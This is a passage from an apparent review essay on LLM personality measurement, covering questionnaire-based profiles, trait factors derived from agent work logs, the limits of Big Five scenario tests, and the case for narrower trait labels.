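The choice of models probably matters too. In a sample of only nine models, one unusual model can create large differences, and many of the strongest contrasts involved Kimi-K2. A sample of 244 is likely to include more models that answer erratically, which would lower the share of variance that comes from differences between models.

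Language is a poor explanation for the profiles. Switching between Chinese and English changed them, but classifiers trained on English answers still recognised up to 78% of the Chinese answers, and classifiers trained on Chinese answers recognised up to 73% of the English ones.

Most of the apparent conflict comes from the statistics. A small share of variance can be enough to identify a model, because a classifier combines many answers. Suppose a share *s* of the variance in each answer lies between models, and the differences are independent from item to item. Over *n* items, two models typically differ by

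$$d = \sqrt{\frac{2ns}{1-s}}$$

standard deviations of the random variation. With *s* = .03 and 157 items, *d* is about 3.1. A classifier that knew both models' average answers could then tell which of the two had filled in the questionnaires about 94% of the time. The assumptions are idealised, but they show that a share of 3% does not make models indistinguishable.

Recognising a model is also much easier than measuring its traits. A habit of choosing 4 would help a classifier identify a model without showing whether the model is agreeable, and Meyer and colleagues attribute most of the variation between models to this kind of response bias. Shao and colleagues do not claim that their profiles are human-like personalities. Their socially desirable scales tend to rise together while the undesirable ones fall, which is some of the overlap that Zierahn and colleagues found. Models can therefore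 have stable, recognisable ways of answering that the five traits summarise badly.

### Traits from the logs of working agents

If the human traits fit poorly, researchers can look for traits in what models do. Contreras and *Persona Cartography* derived their factors from models' answers to questions, but Zhao and colleagues used logs of agents at work instead of questionnaires. They collected 345,667 logs of tasks such as programming, research, customer dialogues and office work, and drew their sample of 80 models from these.

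The researchers measured both the actions and the language in each log. For actions, another model, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled short quotes from every step as planning, reasoning, executing and so on. The researchers turned these labels into 211 features, such as how often planning follows a check of the results. For language, a word-counting program measured 107 features, including pronouns, polite words and emotional tone. The researchers then used a statistical model to remove the average effects of the task and of the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools.

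Factor analysis of the 79 features that passed their tests for a trait gave two factors for actions and four for language:

| Trait | What a high scorer does | High scorers | Low scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | States its next step almost every time | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K3 | GPT-5.1, o3 |
| Deliberate | Analyses what it has just seen before acting | Kimi K2.7 Code, Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 Nano |
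| Talkative | Writes full sentences, whether long or short | GPT-4o, Llama 3 models | GPT-5 Codex models |
| Responsible | Uses words such as "we", "you" and "please" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o | Qwen3.7 Plus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Energetic | Narrates its own checks with interjections such as "Great" | DeepSeek V3.2 Exp, MiniMax M2.1 | GPT-5.6, Kimi K3 |
| Absolutist | Uses many words such as "not", "never" and "always" | Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 | Most models are near the average |

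Some of these traits sound like the Big Five, but they had little relation to the models' Big Five self-reports. Planfulness correlated .12 with conscientiousness, and energy correlated .07 with extraversion. Responsibility correlated −.20 with agreeableness, which is the opposite of the expected direction and not statistically significant.

None of the six traits resembles neuroticism. Negative tone, one of the language features, failed at least one of the three tests for a trait, while positive tone passed them all. The setting may explain this as much as the models do, since an agent repairing software has little reason to express worry. Logs of conversations with distressed users might produce a different set of traits.

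The names are also broader than the features justify. A model scores high on responsibility by writing "please" and "we", and could do so while ignoring half the task. The researchers chose the names after the analysis, so a reader who takes "responsible" in its everyday sense reintroduces the human trait the method was meant to avoid.

The two action factors were stable. When the researchers repeated the analysis 12 times, leaving out one kind of task each time, both reappeared with nearly the same loadings. The language factors were less stable, varying in number from three to six. But stability across tasks doesn't guarantee that the labels are right. On 56 steps labelled by both a person and GPT-OSS-120B, agreement was low (a kappa of .30 overall and .22 for planning), and the model found planning in twice as many steps as the person did. Random errors would largely average out over so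 many logs, but if the model mistakes one developer's writing style for planning, that developer's models will score too high on planning in every task.

Some of the factor structure may also arise because several features count the same habit. A model that plans at almost every step will score high on planning after a check, planning after a decision and planning early in the task. These three features will form a factor even if planning is unrelated to any other behaviour. A human trait such as conscientiousness is a stronger claim because it links habits that researchers can count separately, such as tidiness and punctuality.

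Trait scores also change across model generations. Responsibility correlated −.68 with release date and planfulness correlated .42, so the factors partly describe how developers' training has changed. Later models could differ on other traits. The sets of traits derived from models don't yet agree well enough for any of them to replace the Big Five as a standard.

### What scenario tests inherit

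A scenario test avoids asking a model to describe itself, but its author still chooses which traits to measure. Someone who writes 40 scenarios for each of the Big Five will get five scores for every model, however many ways the models actually differ. TRAIT developed its scenarios from questionnaire statements, so they kept the questionnaire's division into traits. Checking that each answer option looks agreeable or disagreeable doesn't test whether that division fits language models.

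The test's own data can show whether agreeableness is a separate trait in models. If it is, a model's score on half of the agreeableness scenarios should predict its score on the other half better than its conscientiousness score does. If both predict it equally well, the agreeableness and conscientiousness scores are measuring the same thing, perhaps how thoroughly the developer trained the model as an assistant. The comparison needs many models from different developers.

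The choice of traits also determines what a test leaves out. Two assistants may get the same five scores even though one asks before deleting a file and the other deletes it and explains afterwards, because raters could count either behavior as conscientious. Someone deciding which assistant to trust with their files may care more about this difference than about any of the five scores, but a test would show it only if its author had thought to look for it.

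Researchers could instead start with a broad sample of situations, have raters describe the models' replies using many different words, and use factor analysis to find which descriptions go together across models. Psychologists identified the five human traits in a similar way, starting with words from the dictionary that describe people. Such a study would be expensive, and the number of independently trained models would limit how many factors it could reliably find.

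### Describing replies without claiming five factors

Trait words can still be meaningful even though the five-factor structure fails. Readers may agree that one reply is warm and another anxious without believing that five underlying dimensions produced the text. Psychologists also dispute the status of such dimensions. Revelle (2024), in *The seductive beauty of latent variable models*, criticises a tendency to treat statistical structures as real things without examining how useful they are.

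On this weaker view, an agreeableness rating summarizes how certain replies came across. It needs a clear definition and raters who agree, but not the human factor structure. A developer could have people rate how two versions of an assistant reply to the same 40 customer complaints, and report that the newer version sounds warmer. If customers find the newer version gushing, the developer can change it and measure again.

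A rating of an assistant's warmth doesn't justify conclusions about the rest of the human trait. Psychologists group warmth with trust and cooperation because warm people also tend to be somewhat more trusting and cooperative. That grouping comes from human data, so a developer can't assume that a warmer assistant will also be more trusting of a suspicious email or more willing to follow a harmful instruction. Giving a model a human percentile also makes no sense without measurement invariance, which means that the test measures the same trait in the same way in models and people. Saying that a model apologised because it is neurotic explains nothing if the apologies are the only evidence of neuroticism.

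A narrower name would prevent some of these mistakes. "Warmth of tone in replies to complaints" is clumsier than "agreeableness", but it describes what the raters saw. A tester who keeps the five familiar labels should report the correlations between them across models alongside the scores, because five ratings that rise and fall together contain little more information than one.
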